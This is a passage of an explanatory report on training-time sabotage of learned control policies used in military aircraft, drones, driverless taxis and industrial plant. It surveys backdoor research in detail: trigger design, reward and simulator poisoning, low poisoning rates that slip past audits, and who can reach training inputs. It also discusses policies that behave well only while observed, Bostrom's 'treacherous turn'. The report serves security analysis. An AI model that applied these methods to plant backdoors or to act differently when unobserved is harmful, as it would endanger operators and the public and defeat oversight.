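# Training-time sabotage of learned control policies in defence, transport and infrastructure

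## Learned control policies and where they are in use

A control policy is a function that takes a machine's sensor readings and returns the machine's next action. A thermostat's policy, for example, might be to switch the boiler on if the room is below 19 degrees. In a learned control policy, the function is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The procedure uses either the policy's own trial and error or records of how people and older controllers behaved.

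Learned control policies have flown fighter jets in mock dogfights, they steer taxis through city traffic, and one has run part of a chemical plant. Operators often buy these policies from someone else and seldom see everything that shaped them. This leaves room for training-time sabotage, in which someone deliberately alters the training, or the finished weights before delivery, so that the policy serves the saboteur. The seriousness of the risk depends first on how these policies are made and who makes them.

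### How a machine learns a policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by letting it act and strengthening the actions that lead to more reward. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, write as M = (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states, a state being a full description of the situation at one moment, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each possible next state once the machine has taken an action. R is the reward function, which attaches a number to each step, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, π, gives a probability to each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

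G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A real machine never has the full state, only an observation such as a camera image, a set of laser distances, or a few pressures and temperatures. So in practice the policy is a function of observations, sometimes of the last several, and it responds the same way to two situations that produce the same sensor readings.

Suppose engineers want a small ground vehicle to cross an open yard with a few crates in it and reach a gate on the far side. The observation is sixteen laser distance readings and the bearing of the gate. The actions are a steering angle and a speed. The engineers set a reward of +100 for reaching the gate, −100 for hitting a crate and −0.5 for every other step, with γ at 0.99. A direct route that reaches the gate on the twentieth step has a discounted return of about 74, compared with about 51 for a wide detour that takes forty steps and about −91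 for a crash on the twentieth step.

At the start the weights are random and the vehicle drives into crates. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it had estimated, and shifts the weights so that actions with better results than estimated become more likely. After thousands of attempts, the vehicle drives round the crates. The engineers wrote only the reward and never told the vehicle what a crate is. The policy learned the rest from training in the yard, so anything odd in the yard would have made the policy odd too.

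Two other common quantities are V(s), the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a), the expected return if the machine first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Some algorithms, such as Deep Q-Networks, estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate, while others, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, adjust the action probabilities directly.

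### Where the experience comes from

Few companies can afford thousands of crashes, so most RL happens in a simulator. The simulator receives an action and returns the next state. Rathbun and colleagues point out that in widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, the user's own code then computes the reward. Simulation is fast and harmless, but no simulator matches the world exactly. Engineers commonly compensate with domain randomisation, varying friction, mass, delays and sensor noise from one attempt to the next in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range.

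Offline RL trains without a simulator, using a log of observations, actions and rewards that an earlier controller or human operator produced. The algorithm looks for a policy that would have earned more reward. It cannot test actions, so it has little information about situations and actions that the log rarely covers. Imitation learning is simpler still. It uses no reward and trains the network to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded observation. Its known weakness is drift. A small error takes the vehicle into a situation that the human driver never encountered, the records contain no good action to copy, and the next error is larger.

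Developers mix training methods, often starting with imitation and finishing in a simulator. The choice of method matters for security because it determines whether the policy depends on the people who wrote the simulator, those who recorded, stored and labelled the training logs, or both.

A trained policy is also hard to check by reading. A programmer reviewing ordinary control software can find the line that makes an aircraft climb when it drops below 10,000 feet, or a line that should not be there. The policy's file contains only arrays of decimal weights. Any one response, such as slowing down near a crate, depends on many weights at once, most of which also affect other responses. Reviewing the training code helps, but the same code produces a different policy when run on different data.

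### Combat aircraft

Learned policies for combat aircraft are still in trials, but the trials have moved quickly. The United States has now ordered production aircraft that will carry autonomy software.

The public record begins with Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2022 its developers loaded their AI software into the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 rebuilt as a flying testbed. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the software had progressed from simulated dogfights to live flight in less than three years. In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the team changed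 more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board had an independent way to switch the AI off but never had to use it during the dogfights.

Several organisations contributed the policies, which the field calls "agents". Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, built the software framework that connected all the partners' agents to the aircraft. The fullest account of the training is *Autonomy for the World*, by the American company Shield AI, one of the suppliers. It is a promotional account of the company's own work, but it is more specific about method than official statements are. In it, a lead engineer describes RL running around the clock in simulation, at millions of dogfights a day, with a league system that matched the best agents against ever stronger opponents. Before flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of its offensive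 matches and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. Training continued after flights began. When test pilots found that the AI closed too aggressively for a gunshot, the engineers built a limit on closing speed into the training. They made such changes from one sortie to the next, so the policy that flew on a later day was not the one that had passed the first checks.

Have Remy, a 2025 project on evading missiles, relied on domain randomisation. Aerospace America reported that Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best to more realistic ones. At least five reached the final phase of about half a dozen flights on the X-62A, in which the crew loaded the agents from a tablet and the missiles were simulated. The agents usually did what pilots expected, but one that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose over, lifting the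 crew out of their seats. The participants considered the project a success because it showed that skills learned in simple simulators can transfer to a real jet. The episode also shows that sabotage would be hard to spot by eye, since an honestly trained policy can fly in ways pilots don't expect.

More recent tests have replaced some of the simulated inputs with real ones. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. A parallel project put a third party's agent into the aircraft's computer and evaluated rules meant to keep it within the operators' limits. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot on board who could take over by flipping a switch. DARPA will now use several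 such F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which is aimed at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range had become routine by September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

Learned control policies have also flown some uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a three-hour flight controlled by agents the laboratory had developed, operating within a multilayer safety framework. The US Navy has tried Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, on jet-powered target drones. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called this its first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight.

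The nearest thing to a fielded product is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a drone that accompanies crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* describes aircraft that will carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction from the pilots they fly with. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of two models, at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade out of an eventual fleet of about 1,000. It buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Six vendors hold the basic contract: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing in two six-month rounds to become the main supplier, which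 the Air Force plans to choose by summer 2027. The Air Force can order licences from any of the six for six years, and a government-owned architecture lets one vendor's software run on another's airframe.

Hivemind first flew Anduril's aircraft in February, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). By November it was flying several CCAs in formation with tactics for fighting beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Both CCA models have also fired missiles, but neither test is evidence that a learned policy chose to shoot. One fired at a digital target, in a programme that first checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire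 test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The other launched a missile from its internal bay, according to Singsit (2026) in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

It is unclear from the contract announcement how much of the CCA software is learned. Shield AI writes that it uses RL "where appropriate", which suggests a mixture of trained networks and conventional code. For sabotage risk, the purchasing model matters more than the proportion, because the Air Force will accept frequent updates from competing companies, each with its own simulators and data, for aircraft that other companies built.

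### Drones and ground vehicles

Learned components are already in use in the war in Ukraine, though they do a narrower job. Terminal guidance lets a drone follow a target over the last stretch, when jamming may have cut the operator's link. The Ukrainian news report *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026) describes a large defence ministry trial of such modules against moving ground targets, intended to help the ministry buy the best ones quickly. It adds that autonomous guidance is already in use on the battlefield. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (news agency УНН, September 2026) reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

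At least one Russian drone may have chosen its own target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. A recogniser, which labels what the camera sees, is only part of a control policy, and ordinary guidance code can do the steering. A saboteur could still misdirect the drone by corrupting the recogniser's training, because the drone goes where the recogniser places the target.

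These systems learn from combat footage, which is now shared between countries and companies, and in the two cases below the firms training the models did not film it. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine has opened its battlefield data to British firms through a platform called Avengers AI Labs. Up to twelve companies may train on five million frames, but the data may not leave Ukraine's protected system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train AI for drones.

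Learned control is less advanced in military ground vehicles. DARPA's RACER programme drove uncrewed vehicles across rough country at speed, typically using neural networks trained to judge terrain and a more conventional planner to choose the path.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are probably the largest use of learned driving in service today. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu does the same in China. Early driverless cars used neural networks mainly for perception and hand-written rules for driving decisions, but neural networks now make more of those decisions.

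In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo researchers trained a driving policy by imitation on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. They found that this was not enough and had to add invented mishaps, such as a car pushed off its lane, to teach the network to recover. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a Waymo team trained on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and added RL in simulation, which cut failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. By December 2025, Waymo said that one large model was the basis for the driver in the car, the simulator and an automated critic of the driving, and that a separate onboard layer checked planned trajectories.

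In 2024, Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. That version required a human driver to supervise it.

Fewer outsiders have the access needed to sabotage training at a driverless taxi company such as Waymo than at an air force, because Waymo records its own data, builds its own simulator, trains its own policy and runs its own cars. Waymo's staff still have that access, and pretrained models can come from outside the company. For example, EMMA, a research driving model that Waymo published in 2024, builds on Google's general-purpose Gemini.

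### Cooling, power grids and industrial plant

Cooling was the first infrastructure use to attract wide attention. In 2018 Google described a system that read a data centre's sensors every five minutes and used neural networks, trained on the sites' own sensor history, to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system chose the best permitted settings by searching over these predictions, rather than with a learned policy, and sent them to the plant, where the local control system checked them again. It cut cooling energy by about 30% on average. Google and DeepMind later tested RL in two commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The agents learned largely from logs of the existing controllers and cut energy use by about 9% and 13% (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

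In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an RL policy control distillation at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Its engineers had first trained the policy in a simulator of the plant and checked it against past operating data. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

Most published work on learned control of power grids describes research rather than operational use. The French grid operator RTE has run a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which agents reroute power through a simulated grid to prevent overloads. Competitors train their agents on a simulator that the organisers supply. Even a winning agent is far from being approved to switch real high-voltage lines.

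### The argument for taking sabotage seriously

Organisations in these sectors often rely on policies they did not train. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in neural networks, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that organisations which take models from vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the original training data. Evidence of attacks in the field is scarce, however. DARPA's *SABER* programme, which aims to build a team that tests military AI by attacking it, covers ground and air systems that could be in service within one to three years. According to its description, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

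The argument that sabotage is a serious risk therefore depends on five premises, and it fails for any machine where one of them is false.

1. Much of what shapes a policy, including data, simulators and pretrained parts from outside, goes into training unchecked.
2. Someone with a motive to sabotage the policy can reach at least one of those inputs.
3. A small change there can plant hidden behaviour that waits for a chosen signal and works on a real machine.
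4. Acceptance tests and inspection of the finished network can miss that behaviour.
5. The system around the policy, including its safety monitors and human operators, may not contain the harm once the behaviour appears.

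## What training-time sabotage is

Researchers call a policy backdoored if it performs like a clean policy when no trigger is present and takes the saboteur's action when one is. The trigger is a signal the saboteur chose. A policy that passes its trials and misbehaves later is far more useful to an enemy than one that is simply worse, because the buyer would see the worse policy fail its trials and send it back.

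### The two conditions

Rathbun and colleagues state both conditions for the buyer's own task, a Markov decision process M with states S. A trigger function, δ, turns an ordinary state s into a triggered state δ(s), for example by adding a patch to a camera image. S_δ is the set of all triggered states. It has no member in common with S, so a triggered state never comes up by chance. The saboteur picks a target action, a⁺. If π is the policy that clean training would have produced and π⁺ is the poisoned one, the saboteur wants to make two quantities as small as possible:

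Attack success: E[ L(π⁺(δ(s)), a⁺) ]

Attack stealth: E[ |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)| ]

E is an average over the ordinary states s, and in the second line also over training runs. L is the error in the policy's response to a triggered state, measured against the saboteur's chosen action a⁺. If the machine picks from a fixed set of actions, L is 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability that it does something other than a⁺. If its actions are continuous, like a steering angle, L is the expected distance between the action it takes and a⁺. V is the expected return in M. So the first line is small when the trigger reliably produces a⁺, and the second is small when the poisoned policy gets about the same return as a clean one in normal use.

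The ground vehicle in the yard might choose from a few steering and speed settings. S contains only the laser readings that the yard can produce. δ might set one of the sixteen distances to a value longer than the yard, and a⁺ might be full speed straight ahead. If the poisoned policy picks that action in 97% of triggered states, the first quantity is 0.03. If its expected return is 73 and a clean policy's is 74, the second is 1.

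The buyer cannot easily check the second condition, because it compares π⁺ with π and the buyer receives only π⁺. The condition also compares returns, not actions, so a poisoned policy can steer quite differently from a clean one and still count as stealthy. A difference in steering would be weak evidence of sabotage, since two clean training runs that start from different random weights also produce policies that steer differently.

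*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the first work to plant backdoors in RL policies, added a third condition, that a clean policy must perform about equally well with and without the trigger. This rules out signals that would disrupt any policy. For example, covering a vehicle's camera can make it crash even if nobody tampered with its training.

Later work has kept the two main conditions but broadened what counts as a trigger and a response. In *BehaviorGuard* (2026), the response is a whole alternative policy, which might deliberately lose a game or disrupt a team. The trigger can be instant, such as a patch in one camera frame, or sequential, such as a particular series of moves by an opponent. *CS-GBA* (2026) applies the same conditions to offline RL, where the saboteur can alter only the recorded data used for training.

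### LavaWorld, a worked example

TrojAI, the programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, needed hundreds of backdoored policies to test detection methods on. Its evaluation team trained many of them in LavaWorld, a small grid in which a policy moves an agent one square at a time. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava with a single safe gap crosses the middle, and stepping into lava ends the attempt. The policy receives only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of the agent, coded as small whole numbers.

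The normal reward is paid only at the goal:

R = 1 − 0.9 × t/T

Here t is the number of steps taken and T is the maximum allowed. With T at 100, an agent that reaches the goal on step 20 earns 0.82, and one that reaches it on step 80 earns 0.28. An agent that enters the lava earns nothing. A policy trained on this reward learns to find the gap and reach the goal quickly.

To plant the backdoor, the team changed the observations and the reward in some of the training episodes. For the trigger, they multiplied every number in the observation by one constant and added another, which produced observations that never occur in the normal grid. In those episodes, the policy earned the time-discounted reward for entering lava and nothing for reaching the goal. All the other episodes kept the normal observations and reward.

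The team then ran a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, without changing it. The arithmetic shows why that was enough. Suppose one episode in five is poisoned, the agent needs 20 steps to reach the goal, and it needs 10 to reach lava. Three simple policies would then earn the following:

| Policy | Clean episode | Triggered episode | Average in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go to the goal | 0.82 | 0 | 0.66 |
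| Always go to the lava | 0 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Go to the goal unless the trigger is present | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The backdoored policy in the last row has the highest return, so an algorithm that maximises return moves towards it. The policy loses no return in clean episodes, because the network can respond to the two kinds of observation separately. A buyer who tests only on clean episodes therefore measures 0.82 for both the first and last policies.

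Rathbun and colleagues prove a general version of this. They describe poisoned training as training on a second task, M′, which adds triggered states to the ordinary ones and enters them with probability β, the poisoning rate. For their own attack, any policy that is optimal in M′ always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal in the original task, M. Improving the buyer's algorithm so that it maximises return more effectively therefore also helps the saboteur. The proof covers perfectly optimal policies, which real training only approaches. It also assumes that acting at random is a poor strategy, which is true of nearly any task worth automating.

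Rathbun and colleagues' attack does not alter the reward. In LavaWorld, TrojAI's team found that altering the reward was the essential step and often the only one needed. Rathbun and colleagues instead use a simulator that makes the agent's next few moves random whenever it ignores the trigger, and the buyer's own reward function then penalises the agent. Checking the reward code line by line would not reveal the attack.

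The TrojAI team then made triggers from ordinary parts of the scene. In a randomised LavaWorld, lava squares appear in random places and the trigger is five of them in the shape of a cross. Once the agent has seen the cross, only the lava squares in it earn a reward. In another task, the agent passes a pattern of coloured wall squares and must remember it, because the pattern is out of sight by the time the agent reaches the object it has to choose. In a third, a simulated car with laser sensors drives among moving bystanders. If the bystanders move beside or behind the car, it turns away from its target and heads for the obstacle, so the trigger works without anyone tampering with a sensor or sticking anything on a wall.

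Triggers of this kind do not fully fit the formal definition. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger "in-distribution" if the normal environment can produce it. A lava cross is improbable but possible, so the triggered states are no longer separate from the ordinary ones, and a backdoored policy must do worse than a clean one when a cross appears by chance. The stealth condition therefore holds only approximately, though more closely when the trigger is rarer. In their experiment, where extra lava forms a cross or a T with the main line, the loss in ordinary performance was small. The policy reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

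Ashcraft and Karra also sabotaged an already trained policy by retraining it. In a pursuit game, several agents must surround a target. The retrained agent earned reward for coming within one step of completing the circle and lost reward for completing it, so it learned to stay one step away. To an observer, it would look like a teammate that was always about to help, which is harder to recognise as sabotage than an agent walking into lava.

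### How little poisoning the first attacks needed

LavaWorld's trainers controlled everything, so they could poison as much data as they liked. Ashcraft and Karra report that 10% to 20% triggered data often worked well. A saboteur who wants to escape notice must poison a much smaller share, and early research on RL backdoors focused on reducing that share.

Kiourti and colleagues worked with six Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Their trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen. They poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. On those steps the target action earned the highest normal reward and every other action the lowest. If every action had earned the high reward, the network would have learned to expect a high reward when the patch appeared, but not which action to take. The resulting policies played as well as clean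 ones until the patch appeared and then played badly.

They also trained policies to act randomly when the patch appeared, which required poisoning more states. A car that steers randomly when it sees the patch could crash as surely as one that makes a turn the attacker chose.

In 2024, Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, reduced the share of poisoned training steps to 0.003% in Pong and Breakout, or 300 steps in ten million, and to 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders. They poisoned only the moments when the wrong action would do the most damage. In Breakout, for instance, a bad move just before the ball arrives loses a life, while one at the start may not matter. They also adjusted the trigger pattern so that learning it changed the weights in much the same direction as learning the game, which made the network less likely to forget it during the millions of clean steps. The policies took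 the target action in 100% of triggered states in all four games. In the same comparison, TrojDRL reached 99% in Pong but between 16% and 35% in the other three.

An auditor who examined 1,000 steps drawn at random from ten million would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned step at TrojDRL's rate and about a 3% chance at BadRL's.

An attack with a small poisoning rate can still require extensive access. The BadRL attacker could play the clean game as often as necessary to find out which moments mattered, and in the main version could override the agent's actions during training. The Atari rates also do not carry over to machines with continuous controls. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL to three simulated robot tasks and poisoned 1% of steps, the attack success rates were 20%, 26% and 66%. In one of the tasks, the policy's normal return also fell to about a third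 of a clean policy's, which any buyer would notice. Their own attack exceeded 92% success in all three tasks at the same poisoning rate, with little or no loss of normal performance.

Newer attacks lack some of the more obvious signs of early ones. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) argue that earlier methods relied on rewards far outside a task's natural range, so enforcing that range would defeat them. Their attack keeps rewards within the range and still reached 100% success in several environments. Offline RL may be more demanding, since *CS-GBA* allows the saboteur to replace up to 5% of the records. Atari remains the usual test bed, though Rathbun and colleagues and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) have also triggered backdoors on real robots.

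### Faults that resemble sabotage

Several other problems can make a learned policy fail in similar ways, and a buyer who confuses them with a backdoor will look for the wrong evidence.

Some poisoning only degrades performance. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, because the model gets worse at everything. It therefore fails the stealth condition. Attacks that confine the damage to one kind of situation are harder to classify. NIST describes "subpopulation" attacks, which spoil a model's output for every case that shares certain features. For example, a saboteur might corrupt only the records of driving on wet roads at night. If the buyer's trials take place on dry days, the policy passes them, and a wet night later triggers the failure. For practical purposes this meets both conditions,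 although the saboteur cannot choose when the failure happens. It does not fit easily with NIST's statement that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time, because a saboteur whose trigger occurs naturally does not need to control the inputs.

An attacker can also leave training alone and craft an input to attack a clean policy at run time. Such an input is usually called an adversarial example. It is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that a search procedure has found will change a network's output. An adversarial example exploits a weakness the network already had, whereas a backdoor is a weakness the saboteur put there. The two look much alike from outside, and Reese and colleagues write that a patch which strongly changes a network's output could be either. TrojDRL's third condition separates them in principle, since a clean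 policy would ignore a planted trigger, but applying it requires a clean policy for comparison.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) further narrows the gap between planted and natural weaknesses. It describes how a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but whose output the trainer can change for any input by altering that input slightly. The alteration can be far smaller than a natural adversarial example requires. Finding it takes a secret key that only the trainer holds, whereas anyone with enough skill can look for natural adversarial examples. The lasting difference is therefore who can use the weakness, and examining how the network responds to inputs would not show that.

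A badly specified reward involves no enemy. If the engineers in the yard had set the penalty for hitting a crate at −1 instead of −100, the vehicle would have learned to clip crates whenever that saved more than two steps. It would do so in every trial, so the engineers would notice and correct the penalty. A policy that learns to misbehave only when nobody is watching would be harder to catch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while its overseers could still switch it off and pursues its own goal once they cannot. Such a policy would satisfy both conditions of a backdoor, with the absence of an observer as the trigger, even though nobody had planted it.

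TrojAI's evaluation team tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) would produce policies that behave well only while observed. They built simple environments in which a signal or a second agent stood in for the observer, and set the rewards so that a policy would earn more reward by behaving well under observation and switching later. According to Reese and colleagues, ordinary RL never produced this behaviour, but the team could easily train it in deliberately through poisoned data or imitation. These were small policies in toy environments, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems. For policies of the size that steer simple machines, it suggests that such behaviour is more likely to have been put there by a person than to have arisen by accident in training.

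A supplier's remote shut-off is harder to distinguish from a backdoor, because a shut-off trained into the policy fits the formal definition of one. A drone trained to land whenever it receives a certain code performs normally without the code and takes a chosen action with it. The shut-off is legitimate if the supplier has told the operator about it and the operator has agreed. But suppose a software firm tells the aircraft manufacturer about the code, perhaps as a way to enforce licence payments, and the manufacturer never tells the air force. To the air force, which would lose its aircraft at somebody else's command, the shut-off is a backdoor whatever the contract between the two companies permits. If the supplier has trained the shut-off into the weights instead of writing it in ordinary software, the operator also has only the supplier's word that the code is the policy's only trigger.

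A clean network can also acquire faults by accident. Training reinforces any pattern that works on the training data, including coincidences. If nearly every picture of a cow has grass in it, a network may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Researchers call such shortcuts natural trojans when a particular input can set them off as a trigger would. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schools usually have playing fields and military bases usually do not, so the network treats a football pitch as strong evidence of a school. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the network mistake it for a school.

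TrojAI's researchers trained a classifier on a public collection of over a million satellite images and found that it had learned shortcuts few people would think to test for. Its error rate on military facilities, for example, differed sharply between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times.

Natural trojans seem to be weaker than planted ones. The same programme searched clean traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would act like its planted triggers. Excluding patches that rediscovered a planted trigger in a poisoned network, no patch of that size worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Large patches worked reliably on clean networks, but mostly because they were so big that the network treated them as the main sign in the picture. These measurements come from image classifiers, so they apply directly to the recognisers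 that guide some drones, but only by analogy to a policy that outputs steering or thrust.

A planted association can look the same in the training data as a natural one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that, without assumptions about how the training data should look, backdoor examples are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. A saboteur could exploit this without forging any records. For example, a firm that supplies driving logs might hold genuine recordings of ten thousand junctions and pass on only those in which a certain model of white van happened to precede a clear road. A policy trained on them might learn to pull out whenever it saw the van. This would be sabotage if the firm chose the recordings for that purpose and a natural trojan if it chose them carelessly, even though the resulting networks could have identical weights.

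### Whether intent matters to a buyer

If malice and carelessness can produce identical networks, intent should count for little when a buyer decides whether to accept a policy. The vehicle pulls out in front of traffic in both cases, and an enemy who discovers an accidental shortcut can exploit it, as the football pitch example shows. An accidental shortcut is worse in one respect, because anyone who finds it can use it, whereas a well-made backdoor works only for someone with the key. TrojAI's researchers prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" for these shortcuts because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate, but they also worried that detectors would raise false alarms over them in clean networks. A strong response to an irrelevant signal is a defect, and the buyer can reject the policy without proving who caused it.

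Intent matters more when the buyer estimates how likely a failure is. If the tests resemble normal use, an accidental fault that seldom shows up in testing will seldom show up in service. A saboteur, however, can choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain and present it when failure will do the most harm. A thousand clean trials are therefore good evidence that a policy is competent but much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Every vehicle in a fleet may also carry the same weights, and so the same flaw. An accidental flaw normally causes trouble wherever the odd circumstance happens to arise, but a saboteur can present the trigger to many vehicles at once.

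Sabotage also requires a different repair from an accidental fault. The supplier can fix an accidental fault by adding the missing cases to the training data and retraining, and the buyer has no special reason to distrust the supplier's other products. If the fault was sabotage, the buyer first has to find out which training input was tampered with and who had access to it, because retraining with the same input may reintroduce the backdoor. Every other policy trained with the same data or simulator also becomes suspect.

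## Unaudited training inputs and who could reach them

To trace sabotage back to one training input, a buyer has to know what all the inputs were and how carefully anyone checked them. "Audited" can describe four levels of checking, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Source known. The buyer knows who made the input and how the supplier obtained it.
2. Unchanged since signing. A digital signature shows that the file is the one its maker released.
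3. Contents examined. Someone independent of the maker has gone through the data or code, looking for anything that should not be there.
4. Training reproduced. An independent party has run the training again from the recorded inputs and obtained the same policy.

Two incidents in ordinary software show why the level of auditing matters. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) cites both as precedents for attacks on learned policies. In one, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software, and installers fetched it instead of the genuine package of the same name. A signature check would have exposed it. In the other, a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression library, added a backdoor and released it in the normal way. Users knew the source and the signature was genuine, so only an examination of the contents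 could have revealed the backdoor.

Training inputs still need to be examined even when the training can be reproduced, because an exact rerun on poisoned data recreates the backdoor. A rerun does reveal changes missing from the records, such as edits to the weights after training.

### Why the data in reinforcement learning are hard to examine

Reviewers can examine recorded data, but it is laborious. LeRobot, an open platform for robot learning, has a community dataset that at one count held 10.6 million frames in 22,900 episodes (Bühler and Schutera, 2026, *!Imperio, smolVLA*). At 20 frames a second, a reviewer could watch all of it in about six days of continuous viewing.

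Reinforcement learning (RL) has no fixed dataset to give an auditor, because the policy's own actions generate the data during training. Watching a billion-step run at 20 steps a second would take about 579 days without a break. Someone would also have to store the steps, which many training programs discard after each update. Rathbun and colleagues add that developers training robots in simulation may run hundreds or thousands of copies of the simulator at once.

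A reviewer who watched a small sample of training would probably see the trigger but might not recognise it. In the robot experiments by Rathbun and colleagues, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps, so any minute of training would contain about a dozen triggered frames. Domain randomisation already adds noise, blank patches and disturbed movements, so a planted disturbance can look like one more of these. To detect the attack, the reviewer would have to notice that one particular pattern often comes before a burst of random movement, and that one particular action prevents it.

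An auditor can examine the simulator's code instead of the data it generates, which is far larger. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators for this reason, though they warn that code analysis can miss things.

### Who can change what

The people who can alter a training input differ greatly in how much of the process they need to see or control. The table is ordered roughly from the least access to the most.

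| Position | What the saboteur must see | What the saboteur must change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributor to a shared dataset | Nothing of the buyer's | A few added recordings |
| Supplier of a practice opponent | What any opponent would see | Only the opponent's own moves |
| Simulator author | The policy's actions | Some observations and some outcomes |
| Firm that holds or labels recordings | The dataset | Observations, sometimes also actions and rewards |
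| Supplier of a pretrained part | Nothing of the buyer's | The weights of that part |
| Author of a training library | Observations and rewards | Rewards, while training runs |
| Anyone who handles the finished policy | The policy's weights | Some of those weights |
| Insider at the developer | Everything | Anything |

### Contributors to shared datasets

Bühler and Schutera trained a small robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns joint positions. They added three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones. In those three, an unusual word came before the instruction and the arm held one fixed pose. When the word appeared anywhere in the instruction, the arm failed in all 90 trials and locked into a fixed position. Without the word, it placed the brick about half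 the time, the same as an arm trained only on clean data.

A single poisoned recording cut the success rate to about 7% when the word was present. This slightly overstates the poisoning's effect, because the unusual word also lowered the success rate of the arm trained on clean data, to about 28%.

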